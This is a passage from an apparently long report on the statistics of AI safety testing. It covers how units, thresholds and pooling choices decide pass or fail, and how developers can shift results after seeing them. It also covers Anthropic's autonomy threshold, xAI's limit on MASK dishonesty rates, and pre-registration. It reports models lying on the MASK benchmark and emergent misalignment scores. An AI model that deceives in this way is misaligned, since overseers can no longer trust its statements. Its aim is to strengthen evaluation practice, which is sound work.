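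The failure is easiest to see in a perfect score. If the office agent had deleted nothing in any of the ten tasks, both standard errors and the upper bound would be zero, implying that the agent never fails. Yet ten clean tasks can't rule out that it always fails on as many as 26% of such tasks, because a random sample of ten would include none of those about 5% of the time.

Chandrahas's software resamples whole clusters instead. For the office agent, a program would draw ten tasks at random from the ten, allowing repeats, calculate their average, and repeat the process thousands of times. The 95th percentile of these averages is 24%, almost the same as the t method's result. The agreement isn't very reassuring, because both calculations depend on the same bad task, and Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling methods also gave intervals that were too narrow with little data.

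Mixed models are another option. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which used the safety benchmarks BBQ and SafetyBench, fitted models in which every prompt has its own baseline, so that repeated runs of a prompt don't count as independent evidence. These models suit tests with several conditions better than a simple average does, but with ten prompts they would still have only ten baselines to estimate from.

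### The same tasks or similar ones

Treating responses as the unit is legitimate if the claim concerns only the scenarios in the test. A company whose agent does exactly the ten tested tasks every night doesn't need to know how it would perform on others. The only uncertainty is what the agent will do on further attempts at the same tasks, and variation between tasks doesn't add to it.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the first is performance on a fixed set of questions, and the second is performance across a broader population of similar questions. A third kind of claim needs no statistics. Chouldechova and colleagues call it descriptive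 because it only summarises the outcomes that testers observed.

| What the claim is about | Standard error | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 responses already collected | none | 9% | pass |
| New attempts at the same ten tasks | 1.7 points | 11.7% | pass |
| Other tasks of this kind | 8.0 points | 23.6% | fail |

The standard error of 2.9 points from the start of this section, which is not in the table, would be right for 100 separately chosen tasks with one attempt each. It is far too small for a claim about other tasks and larger than necessary for a claim about these ten. A cautious tester might still prefer it for the ten, because the 1.7 points are calculated as if the eight clean tasks had no chance of failure, and ten attempts at each can't establish that.

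Most safety claims are implicitly about tasks beyond those tested. A developer's claim that an agent "rarely deletes files without permission" covers more than ten particular prompts. But the scenario-level bound also depends on an assumption. It treats the scenarios as a random sample from a wider set, and testers rarely choose them at random. Miller acknowledges this and describes the wider set of questions as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. If the testers deliberately wrote difficult tasks, the 23.6% applies only to other difficult tasks they might have written.

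The unit can also be too large. The agent's failure rate is 18% in the file category and 0% in the email category, and treating these two figures as the data gives an upper bound of 66%. This calculation makes sense only if files and email are a sample from many categories and the claim covers the rest. If the agent handles only files and email, there is no reason to treat them as a sample.

Kaur argues that the unit should be the whole campaign when attackers adapt. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the reply to the last, has carried out one trial. A second trial would need a fresh start, with a different operator or random seed.

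Clustering is less of a problem when the rule compares two systems on the same scenarios. Suppose the previous version of the office agent failed the folder task ten times out of ten and otherwise did the same as the new one. Its failure rate was 11%, two points higher than the new version's. If the testers treat the two sets of results as unrelated, the difference has a standard error of about 13 points. Subtracting the rates task by task, as Miller recommends, cancels out the difficulty of tasks that are hard for both versions. This reduces the standard error to 2 points, although the whole improvement still comes from one task.

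### Drawing the line

A rule that requires an upper bound below 15% still lets testers choose the formula for the bound. For nine failures in 100 independent responses, the simple formula gives 13.7%, the Wilson formula, which behaves better in small samples, gives 14.8%, and the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method gives 15.2%. The agent passes by the first two methods and fails by the third. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's formula because the exact method tends to be too cautious, while Kaur's reporting template requires the exact method. Testers can also choose between a one-sided bound and the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which gave the chatbot's 16%. All these choices are reasonable, so unless the rule specifies the method, a result near the threshold can pass or fail depending on which one testers use.

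With fewer units, a result is more likely to equal the threshold exactly, in which case "below" and "at most" lead to different verdicts. Ten scenarios scored pass or fail can only produce multiples of 10%, so the result can easily equal a limit of 10% or 20%, whereas a confidence bound almost never equals a round number.

Ties can also occur one step earlier, when testers turn a judge's numerical score for each response into a label. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow data makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. The judge, GPT-4o mini, scored each response from 0 to 100 on coherence and on alignment with human values. A coherent response counted as misaligned if its alignment score was low, with the cutoff at 30.

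For a model trained on a legal data set, the misalignment rate was 26.87% when scores below 30 counted as misaligned and 42.00% when scores of 30 or below did. The responses and scores were the same in both cases. The rates differed by 15 percentage points because the judge gave so many responses a score of exactly 30. If the maximum acceptable misalignment rate were 30%, the model would pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

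The researchers then replaced the judge's single score with an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. For example, a response with a 60% chance of getting 30 and a 40% chance of getting 20 scores 26. These averages rarely fall exactly on a whole number, and the misalignment rate was 32.71% with either inequality.

Weighting removes the tie, but 32.71% isn't necessarily the true rate. A cutoff of 25 or 35, or a different judge, could change it. On responses from a model trained on unpopular aesthetic preferences, switching the judge from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini raised the rate from 3.72% to 8.02% with the same cutoff and unweighted scores. Gupta and colleagues could not calculate weighted scores for GPT-5 mini because OpenAI doesn't release the necessary probabilities. They recommend that researchers state whether the boundary value counts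 and treat the rates as relative measures, not as guarantees of safety.

### The burden of proof

The office agent fails under the scenario-level calculation, although nobody has shown that its failure rate is above 15%. An upper-bound rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show that the rate is low enough. A rule could instead put the burden on critics and fail the agent only if the *lower* bound is above 15%. The agent would then pass whether the testers counted responses or scenarios. So would an agent that failed its only attempt, because the lower bound would be only 5%. A rule based on the average alone puts the burden of proof on neither side, and it treats 9 failures in 100 the same as 900 in 10,000.

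If critics have to prove danger, a developer does best to test as little as possible. An upper-bound rule rewards more testing, but if the unit is wrong, it rewards repeating the same tasks. Acceptable systems will also often fail small tests under this rule. If the office agent's true rate is 9% and its failures are as unevenly spread as they were here, the testers would need about 50 tasks to get an upper bound below 15% even slightly more than half the time.

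Kaur derives the burden of proof from the costs of the two possible errors. Let $L$ be the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Releasing the system is then the better choice only if the odds that it is unsafe are no more than 1 to $L$. If those odds were $O_0$ before the test, the result has to multiply them by no more than

$$\tau=\frac{1}{L\,O_0}.$$

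A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, and starts from even odds that the release is unsafe, needs a result that cuts those odds by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "safe" means 0.5%, Kaur calculates that this would take 915 trials without a failure. For rates a tenth as large, it would take 9,204. The trials have to be approximately independent, and attempts at the same prompt usually aren't, so 92 prompts with ten attempts each would not normally be enough even at the higher rates.

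Gupta and colleagues discuss the objection that demanding strong evidence can be dangerous. Calls for more evidence have delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels, and waiting is unwise if a missed danger does far more harm than a false alarm. They reply that weak evidence can justify precautions such as monitoring and incident reporting, as long as researchers don't present it as settled. For the office agent, a bound of 23.6% is a good reason to withhold a pass, but it doesn't show that the agent fails in nearly a quarter of tasks.

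Kaur's formula makes the value judgement explicit, but the people who apply it still have to make that judgement. A developer who accepts the regulator's cost ratio but puts the initial odds of an unsafe system at 1 to 10 needs only a tenfold reduction, which takes 458 clean trials instead of 915. Someone has to set both the initial odds and the cost ratio before the results come in. Otherwise, a developer whose test fell short could still pass by claiming to have been more confident from the start.

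## What can be changed once the results are known

Testers can change any of these choices after seeing the results. There are eight common ways to do this, and each can have an innocent reason, so an outsider has to look for the traces that a change leaves. The example is again the office agent, which failed nine times in 100 attempts, eight times at the folder task and once at the backup task.

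### Eight changes and their traces

Changing the unit takes the least work. Suppose an agent passes the evaluation if fewer than 15% of tasks have at least one failed response, but 20% do. If its developer reports the share of failed responses instead, the figure is 9% and the agent passes. The change is justified if whoever set the 15% threshold meant it to apply to individual responses. Readers can spot the change if an earlier plan or report counted tasks, and they can calculate both rates if the developer publishes the results for each task.

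Testers can also drop or relabel outputs. Suppose a reviewer decides that the instruction to tidy the folder arguably permitted three of the eight deletions. Dropping those attempts gives 6 failures in 97, or 6.2%. Relabelling them as acceptable gives 6 in 100. Some relabelling is necessary because judges make mistakes. An unusual total such as 97 reveals that attempts were dropped, but relabelling doesn't change the total, so readers would need the original labels to notice it.

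The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) discloses that outputs were dropped from a score. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused two of the 29 engineering tasks in a capability test. SpaceXAI excluded those two tasks from Sol's score of 52.1% and stated this under the chart. Counting them as failures would have given about 48.5%, so the exclusion helped a competitor.

Sometimes a developer reports on the wrong set of outputs by mistake. xAI's refusal test has several thousand harmful prompts in six languages, but the company discovered in 2025 that its earlier results covered only the English prompts. It disclosed the error in the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and warned that the old and new results weren't comparable.

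Merging categories can hide a bad one. The office agent failed 18% of attempts at file tasks and none at email tasks, so it fails a limit of 15% per category but passes if the report has a single category called "office work". Splitting a category can also make the main result look better. If the folder task has its own category, the other file tasks have 1 failure in 40, and the developer can describe shared folders as a known problem outside the main result. Testers may have good reasons to merge or split, since small categories give unreliable figures and broad ones can be too vague to act on. Either change leaves a list of categories that differs from the one in the plan or the previous report.

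Merging results can also make a developer's model look riskier. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines how OpenAI reported the persuasiveness of GPT-4o in 2024. Under thresholds OpenAI had registered in advance, the model's voice was low risk and its text was "marginally" medium risk. OpenAI rated persuasion as a whole "medium", the higher of the two. Samadi worries that readers are more likely to remember the label than the qualification.

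Testers can lower the response-level rate by running extra attempts on tasks where the system does well. Repeating the office agent's clean tasks lowered its rate to 3.5%. Testers can also keep going until the figure happens to fall below the limit and then stop, which gives a borderline system several chances to pass. Wanting more data is a legitimate reason to run extra attempts in either case. Uneven numbers of attempts per task are a sign of selective repetition, but early stopping is hard to detect unless the testers announced the total number of attempts beforehand.

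Replacing the mean with another statistic can change the result drastically. The median of the agent's ten failure rates is zero, and would stay there until the agent had failed at least once on five of the ten tasks. Its worst rate is 80%. A tester might prefer the median because one badly written task can't distort it, or the worst rate because a customer may depend on that task. The change is easy to see because the report has to name the statistic, but a reader who sees only a median of zero can't tell how often the agent failed on the other tasks.

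Developers often have several variants of a model and can choose to report only the one that did best. This misleads customers who use the other variants and makes the reported one look safer than it is. If a developer ran the ten tasks on four identical copies of the office agent and published the lowest rate, chance alone would make that rate nearly two points too low on average. A developer may have to leave a variant out because the test doesn't work on it. An omitted variant usually shows up as a blank cell in a table or a product with no safety results.

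Replacing the test set can change all the results at once. If the testers swapped the folder task for one that the agent always gets right, its failure rate would fall to 1%. Tests do need replacing when they contain errors, leak into training data or become too easy, and the replacement usually has a new name or version number. Anthropic replaced the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because it had become too easy, so the change can't have turned a failing result into a passing one. In tests of dangerous capabilities, however, a maximum score is the bad result, so a developer who switches to a harder test may bring the model back below the warning level.

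Finally, a developer can change the limit instead of the figure. The file category's 18% would pass if the limit were 20% rather than 15%. First limits are often guesses, and some developers admit this. In a draft risk policy from February 2025, xAI (2025) gave the limit for a virology skills test as "X% (e.g. 15%)", next to expert virologists' average of 22.1%, and promised to set the limits later.

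A dated list of changes is the best record of a moved threshold. Anthropic keeps one for its safety policy. In May 2025, the company amended a footnote to one of its security standards. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covers, and the amendment widened the exclusion to both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. This change made the standard easier to meet, and the log includes its date. Anthropic also added a dated note to the Claude Opus 4 system card when it corrected wrong numbers for a coding test.

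### Choosing among rules

A developer who can choose a rule after seeing the results has more than one chance to pass. Suppose there are five rules, and each would wrongly pass an unsafe system 5% of the time. If $A_i$ is the event that rule $i$ wrongly passes it, then

$$\max_i P(A_i)\;\le\;P(A_1\cup\dots\cup A_5)\;\le\;\sum_i P(A_i).$$

Suppose each of five rules has a 5% chance of wrongly passing the system. The chance that at least one passes it is 5% if all five err on the same test results, and 25% if no two err together. If their errors are independent, it is $1-0.95^5$, or 22.6%.

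Rules that use the same labels are unlikely to be independent, because a lucky set of responses helps the system under most of them. If each rule compares a normally distributed figure with its own threshold, and every pair of figures has a correlation of 0.8, the chance of at least one wrong pass is about 12%.

Some additional rules don't improve the developer's chance of passing. With the same limit, any system that passes on the any-of-k rate also passes on the scenario-level rate, so a developer who can choose between them is no more likely to pass than one who always uses the scenario-level rate. A choice of rules is more useful to someone looking for a pass when each rule can pass a system that the other fails, as two ways of excluding disputed responses can.

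The 5% is an assumption, and it can be far too low for an upper bound that ignores clustering. If evaluators can choose the rule after seeing the results, a wrong pass is at least as likely as it would be under the most lenient rule.

Testers who want five rules can tighten each one until it wrongly passes an unsafe system only 1% of the time. The chance that at least one rule wrongly passes an unsafe system is then at most 5%, however much the rules overlap. Testers can also require a system to pass all five rules, but then more safe systems will fail. If each rule wrongly fails a safe system 20% of the time and the errors are independent, a safe system will fail at least one rule 67% of the time.

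### Anthropic's autonomy threshold

Anthropic (2023) promised stricter safeguards for models that reached certain levels of danger in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A model would reach AI Safety Level 3 if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic defined this as a 50% aggregate success rate on tasks, described in an appendix, that would take an expert roughly two to eight hours. It listed five tasks as "placeholders" and wrote that they would almost certainly change substantially. Participants quoted these passages in the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong forum post about the policy's second version.

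In a May 2024 report on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic applied the 50% threshold to a suite of five tasks, so the model had to succeed at three to reach it. A task counted as a success if the model completed it in at least one of ten attempts. Counting a single success in ten is the cautious choice because success is the dangerous outcome. A model that succeeded once at each of three tasks would reach the threshold with 3 successes in 50 attempts (6%), while one that succeeded every time at two tasks and never at the others would stay below it with 20 (40%).

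Succeeding at least once in ten attempts also differs slightly from succeeding 10% of the time, which is how the post's author paraphrased the rule elsewhere. A model with a true success rate of 10% on a task has only about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a model with a true rate of 5% still has a 40% chance.

Anthropic called its line for Claude 3 Opus a "yellow line", or warning. The post's author objected that the 50% had been the threshold itself in the 2023 policy, so Anthropic had treated a binding commitment as a warning. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied that the difference was only in terminology, because the company used "yellow line" to mean the score above which testers could no longer rule out the dangerous ability, and reaching it should trigger the next safety level.

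The critic wasn't convinced until another participant compared the wording of the two documents. The policy applied the 50% to a whole class of tasks, of which the five were only examples, while the report applied it to those five. On this reading, Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy. The critic apologised and corrected the claim elsewhere.

The participant who settled the dispute still thought the five tasks made a poor warning line, because a model above the threshold could easily succeed at only two of them. If the five are a random sample and the model can do 60% of all such tasks, it will succeed at two or fewer about 32% of the time.

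When Anthropic published the second version, it acknowledged that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in its latest evaluations, and conceded that one could read the old policy as requiring an amendment first. It justified the change by saying that the new tasks were a stronger test of the same ability. The employee also admitted that testers had fallen well short of getting the best performance out of the model, but thought the model was too far from the thresholds for this to matter.

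The documents show that Anthropic used the same percentage for a threshold and a warning, and that it changed the tasks before it had clarified the policy. There is no evidence that it did either to avoid an unwelcome result. Claude 3 Opus stayed below that percentage, so the verdict was the same whether the percentage was called a threshold or a warning.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) then dropped the number. A model would reach the new autonomy threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, or dramatically speed up the scaling of AI. Anthropic's general reason for the rewrite was that rules in a fast-moving field should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". A critic from SaferAI, which assesses developers' risk management, argued that without numbers the company could more easily change its standards later. The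 post's author replied that the old thresholds had not been precise either, because the tasks were only illustrative. This reply is strong because a developer who chooses the tasks can turn a 50% success rate into 20% or 80% by making them harder or easier.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) noted at the time. In August, xAI (2025) published a risk policy with a numerical condition for deploying a model, a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on a benchmark called MASK.

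MASK has 1,000 questions. Testers give the model a reason to lie, then ask separately what it believes and compare the answers. xAI calculates the dishonesty rate as the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Questions without a consistent belief therefore count as honest. If a model had consistent beliefs on 800 questions and lied on 430, its rate would be 43%, but it would have lied on 54% of the questions where the test could detect a lie.

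| Model | Variant | Dishonesty rate | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | | 43% | yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | | 71.9% | no |
| Grok 4 Fast | with reasoning | 47% | yes |
| Grok 4 Fast | without reasoning | 63% | no |
| Grok 4.1 | with reasoning | 49% | yes |
| Grok 4.1 | without reasoning | 46% | yes |
| Grok 4.20 | single agent | 27%, modified test | yes |
| Grok 4.20 | several agents | not reported | unknown |
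| Grok 4.5 | high reasoning | 0.67%, new grading | not comparable |
| Grok 4.6 | high reasoning | 1.90%, new grading | not comparable |

Grok 4's model card has the same date as the policy, and the model had been on the market for weeks by then. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI chose the 50% threshold before or after it knew the 43% result.

The clearest breach of the limit came six days later, when xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported the 71.9% without mentioning the limit. xAI said the result raised no serious concerns because the model was for programming and wasn't expected to be widely used as a general assistant. But the limit has no written exception for programming models, and xAI had run the test because people could use this one for general chat. xAI seems to have deployed a model that failed the company's own criterion, unless it applied an unwritten exception that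 readers couldn't have known about.

Whether Grok 4 Fast meets xAI's limit depends on the variant, and xAI doesn't specify which variant has to meet it. The model passes with reasoning and fails without it, and the average of the two rates, 55%, would also fail. *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (xAI, 2025) discloses both rates. xAI also tested an instruction to answer truthfully, which lowered the rates to 21% with reasoning and 54% without, so the variant without reasoning would still have failed. xAI wrote in one passage that it had put such an instruction into Grok 4 Fast, but in another that the deployed version didn't have one. It advised customers who needed truthful answers to switch reasoning on and add the instruction themselves.

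Grok 4.1 narrowly met xAI's limit. The variant with reasoning had an observed rate of 49%. If the 1,000 questions are treated as independent, that rate has a standard error of 1.6 points and a one-sided 95% upper bound of 51.6%. The variant would therefore have failed if xAI applied its limit to the upper bound instead of the observed rate.

xAI (2025) kept the limit when it revised its policy in December. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) then gave 27% on a "modified version" of MASK, without explaining the modification. xAI compared this with 43% for Grok 4, the same figure it had published before, so it may not have run the older model on the modified test. The company suggested that Grok 4.20 was more honest because it followed instructions better. It left out the version with several cooperating agents because MASK has to override the system prompt, which interferes with each agent's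 own instructions.

For Grok 4.5, xAI switched to a grading method it calls MASK-Rectified, which no longer counts a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. There is a good case for this change, since a model that plays a dishonest salesman at a user's request isn't necessarily deceiving anyone. But xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives only the new rate, 0.67%, so readers can't work out how much of the drop from 27% came from better behaviour and how much from the grading. Publishing both gradings for one model would have shown this. xAI also described the figure as a release indicator "rather than a pass/fail result".

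The policy that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June drops the limit and has no numerical pass marks. The final decision instead reflects "an overall judgment" of the evidence. The most recent published rate was well below 50%, so the change doesn't appear to have rescued a model that was about to fail, but it makes later claims harder to check. In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI reported that the model was below the policy's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, but the June policy gives no numbers for those thresholds.

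*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, another LessWrong post, raises the more basic objection that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI. If that is right, a pass would have been weak evidence of safety even if xAI had applied the limit strictly to every variant.

### Who gains from which result

A developer usually gains from a pass because it can then release the product. An outside researcher is more likely to gain from a striking failure, which attracts more attention than a model that behaved well. Most of the eight changes can make a model look worse as easily as they can make it look better. A researcher can switch to an any-of-k rate, exclude refusals, add attempts at the weakest scenario, or report the worst variant. Huang and colleagues' jailbreak comparison and the misalignment rate that depended on scores of exactly 30 are examples.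 Neither is evidence of bad faith, but a high failure rate needs the same checks as a low one.

If a researcher publishes the prompts and tests a model that anyone can use, others can repeat the work. Developers often use private prompts, as xAI does for its refusal test, and they can test versions of a model that nobody outside the company can access. A suspicious pass reported by a developer may therefore be harder to investigate than a suspicious failure reported by a researcher.

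Developers sometimes want a high figure. Anthropic's 2024 policy treats the ability to automate a junior researcher's work as a reason for stricter safeguards. SpaceXAI tested Grok 4.6 on the daily work of its own engineers, including finding faults in training runs, and presented the model's score of 61.1%, the highest in the chart, as progress. A developer that has to report results on similar tasks both to promote a model and to assess its danger has an incentive to choose an easy test for promotion and a hard one for the danger assessment.

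## What pre-registration prevents and what it leaves open

Most of the changes described above depend on someone having seen the results first. Pre-registration prevents those changes, but only if the plan specifies exactly one way to derive the verdict from the labels.

### A plan that settles the verdict

Testers who pre-registered the plan "We will run the office agent ten times on each of ten tasks and report its failure rate" could still report 9%, 10%, 18% or 20% from the same 100 attempts. To prevent testers from choosing the verdict after seeing the results, a plan has to fix the unit, the denominator, the treatment of invalid outputs, the weights, the number of attempts, the point at which testing stops, the decision rule and the threshold. It also has to state what happens if an assumption fails and what claim the result will support, because the right unit depends on the claim.

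Suppose a company will use the agent for exactly the ten tested tasks. A suitable clause might read:

1. The result applies to the ten tasks listed in the annex and to no others.
2. Testers run the version of the agent named in the annex ten times on each task, with a fresh copy of the files each time. They complete all 100 attempts whatever the early results, and then stop.
3. An attempt fails if the agent deletes anything that the task did not tell it to delete. Two reviewers label each attempt separately, and if they disagree, the attempt fails.
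4. If a server error interrupts an attempt, testers repeat it once. If there is still no usable record, the attempt fails. It stays in the denominator.
5. All attempts count equally. The agent passes if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate, by the Wilson formula, is below 15%. With 100 attempts, this means nine failures or fewer.
6. If a task proves faulty, testers calculate the result with and without it, and the agent passes only if it passes both ways. If the developer changes the agent during the test, the old version fails and the new one needs its own test.

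The office agent passes with nine failures, but one more disputed attempt would have made it fail. Under the sixth item, excluding a task can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse, so a developer gains nothing by finding fault with the folder task after the results are in. The sixth item also stops a developer from using a small update to escape poor early results.

If the claim also covered other office tasks, the clause would need a bound based on scenarios, and the testers would find out before the first run that ten tasks are too few.

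### Proposals for registering AI experiments

Machine-learning researchers already test models on data held out of training. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, argue that this isn't enough, because researchers can still choose the question after seeing which version of it gives the best result. They cite an earlier study of how widely social media posts spread. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be right almost 100% of the time, mainly because so few posts do. A model that predicts the number of re-posts from the same data explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could report only the first and present it as a success.

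Their remedy is a two-part form. Before training a model, researchers record the question, the outcome, the data and the measure of success. Before opening the test data, they record the finished model, state whether anyone has already looked at those data, and list any changes to the first part. The second part is included because researchers often learn something while building a model that justifies a change.

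Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose registration for all AI evaluations, including safety tests. They complain that developers explain little in their system cards about why they included particular benchmarks or whether they also ran others without reporting them. Their outline of the protocol, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators choose their analysis in the second phase and deposit the plan in a time-stamped repository at the end of the third, before running any pilots. In the sixth, they publish a report that explains every departure from the plan.

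In the fifth phase, however, evaluators explore the data for unexpected patterns and may adjust the analysis plan before carrying it out. Carro and colleagues describe the plan as "not carved in stone, but pre-registered". Evaluators could therefore change the unit after seeing the results and explain the change in the final report. Readers would know, but the verdict would still depend on the new figure. That may be acceptable in research, where readers can weigh the explanation, but a pass mark also needs a rule about which analysis counts.

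Researchers have cited the low cost of AI experiments both for and against pre-registration. Horton and colleagues doubted in 2023 that registration was worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro concludes the opposite, that a plan has to restrain researchers because cost no longer does. The supporting example is PROSPERO, a registry for reviews of medical research. Re-analysing published studies costs almost nothing, but registering these reviews is now widely endorsed because reviewers have so much freedom in choosing studies and outcomes.

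Vaccaro also argues that publishing code is not enough, even though anyone can rerun it. The code reproduces the reported analysis but doesn't reveal the analyses that the researchers tried and abandoned. Outsiders would have to search for those themselves, and reviewers rarely have the time.

Researchers using Vaccaro's template specify the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, and the prompt and version of any automated judge. They can also register a plan in stages, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. Those who can't justify a single analysis may register several, with a rule for combining them, such as taking the worst result. Testers who were unsure how to count the office agent's failures could register all the rates they consider reasonable and require the agent to pass on every one.

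### Three plans in use

Three papers from 2026 show how pre-registered plans work in practice. Each involved a pooling decision that safety testers also face, though none is a pass-or-fail test of a product.

Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, asked whether a model can safely stop reasoning once it keeps giving the same answer. They tried 3,520 stopping rules on 18 combinations of two models, three mathematics benchmarks and three random seeds. In the data that decided the outcome, one benchmark had 100 problems per seed and the others had eight and six. If every problem had counted equally, the largest benchmark would have contributed 88% of the result. The plan therefore gave each of the 18 combinations equal weight.

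The plan also set three standards in advance. The most cautious required a rule to lower accuracy by no more than one percentage point, to reduce the text the model generates by at least 10%, and to achieve some reduction in at least 80% of the combinations. No rule met any of the three standards. On a separate training portion of the data, 478 rules met the most cautious one, so a team that looked only at that portion could have announced a success.

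Mo and colleagues then repeated the calculation with equal weight for every problem, and again no rule passed. The best rule within the accuracy limit saved 9.13% when problems had equal weight and 0.21% when combinations did. If the plan had required a saving of 9% instead of 10%, the choice of weights could have decided the verdict. Equal weight for combinations also has a drawback, because a single extra mistake on the six-problem benchmark, in one combination, lowers the average accuracy by 0.93 points, almost the entire allowance.

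Mo and colleagues kept the plan in their own project files rather than an outside registry, and computed a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A hash can prove that a published plan is identical to an earlier one, but it can't prove how early that plan was, because it lacks the independent date that an outside registry supplies.

In the second study, *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) examined how a model's score depends on its harness, meaning the prompts, length limits and scoring program around it. They registered that an answer the program couldn't read would count as wrong and stay in the denominator. With its reasoning switched off, one model gave readable answers to 56% of 3,942 test questions and got 20% of all the questions right. Dropping the unreadable answers would have raised its score to 36%. With reasoning on and a tight length limit, the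 same model ran out of space on almost every question, so a score based on readable answers alone would have covered only a handful of questions.

Counting unreadable answers as wrong is cautious in a test of ability, but the cautious choice is less obvious when the test is made of harmful requests, as with the chatbot's blank responses. Fixing the denominator also doesn't settle which answers count as readable. When Xu and Chen applied a stricter scoring rule as a check, one of 13 verdicts in their second study changed from success to failure.

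In their fourth study, they failed to record certain hashes before the first run the plan was meant to govern. They therefore presented all of the study's results as descriptive and did not claim to have tested a hypothesis.

The third paper, *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), changed its planned aggregation unit. It compared four language models on 21,600 predictions of whether a share price would rise or fall. Each model made five predictions for each of 60 companies in each of 18 weeks. The plan was to combine each set of five into one consensus prediction, which gives 1,080 units per model. The published analysis instead used the individual predictions, clustered by week. Fafuła disclosed the change and called it more conservative, because it allows for any correlation between predictions made in the same week.

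That is a fair description of the clustering, since share prices tend to move together and 1,080 units would probably have exaggerated the evidence (though 18 clusters are few). But the change also replaced consensus predictions with individual ones, which changes the quantity being estimated. If three of the five predictions are "up", a majority vote counts the company as "up", while the published analysis counts it as 60% "up". The difference is probably small, since all five predictions agreed at least 91% of the time. Fafuła published the individual predictions, so readers can run the registered analysis themselves.

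One of the registered thresholds was useless because the plan defined low confidence as 0.45 or below, and almost none of the predictions were that low. Fafuła reported that the registered hypothesis was not confirmed, and labelled a new cutoff of 0.60 exploratory because it was set after the data came in. A safety limit can be equally uninformative if every system scores far below it, so it makes sense to check the range of scores on an older system before setting one.

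### Evidence from clinical trials

Medicine has more experience with registration. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

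Registration could have produced this drop by preventing researchers from choosing their main outcome late. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If researchers could have presented that measure as their main outcome, about half of the later trials could have reported success, close to the earlier share.

The comparison can't show that registration caused the drop, because all the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were. Anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain it. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one alternative, that later trials compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, since placebos were about equally common in both periods. But approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, so researchers may have had fewer effective drugs to test. Another reason to doubt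 that registration caused the drop is that 18 of the 25 later trials began before the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Their researchers could register there before publishing, but not before starting.

The later trials are also somewhat clustered, as ten of them came from only four grants. Counting each grant once changes the result from 2 in 25 (8%) to 2 in 19 (11%), so the choice of unit makes little difference here.

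*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) examined whether researchers keep to their plans. For six weeks in 2015, it compared every trial in five leading medical journals with its protocol or registry entry. A changed outcome counted as correctly reported if the researchers openly declared the change. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies. The record looks better when measured by outcome instead of by trial, since 76% of the main outcomes were correctly reported. But the papers also contained 365 new outcomes that the researchers did not declare as new, more than five per trial.

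Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results. All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to declare changes to outcomes.

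An undeclared change of outcome doesn't prove that a result is misleading, and Goldacre and colleagues made no claims about motives. They do cite a 2015 review that included eight studies of how switching outcomes affected statistical significance. Switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

Pre-registration will probably be poorly enforced in AI too. Editors often did nothing even when they had the plan, the report and a list of the differences, and an AI developer's customers are unlikely to be more diligent. The drop in positive results in heart trials is a weaker guide to AI, because heart researchers could choose among many measured outcomes, whereas a safety test often has a single outcome and most of the freedom lies in how to pool it. It is also much easier in AI to run the test secretly before registering a plan. A trial with thousands of patients leaves records at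 hospitals and ethics committees, but a company can test a model overnight without anyone outside knowing.

### Ways around a registered plan

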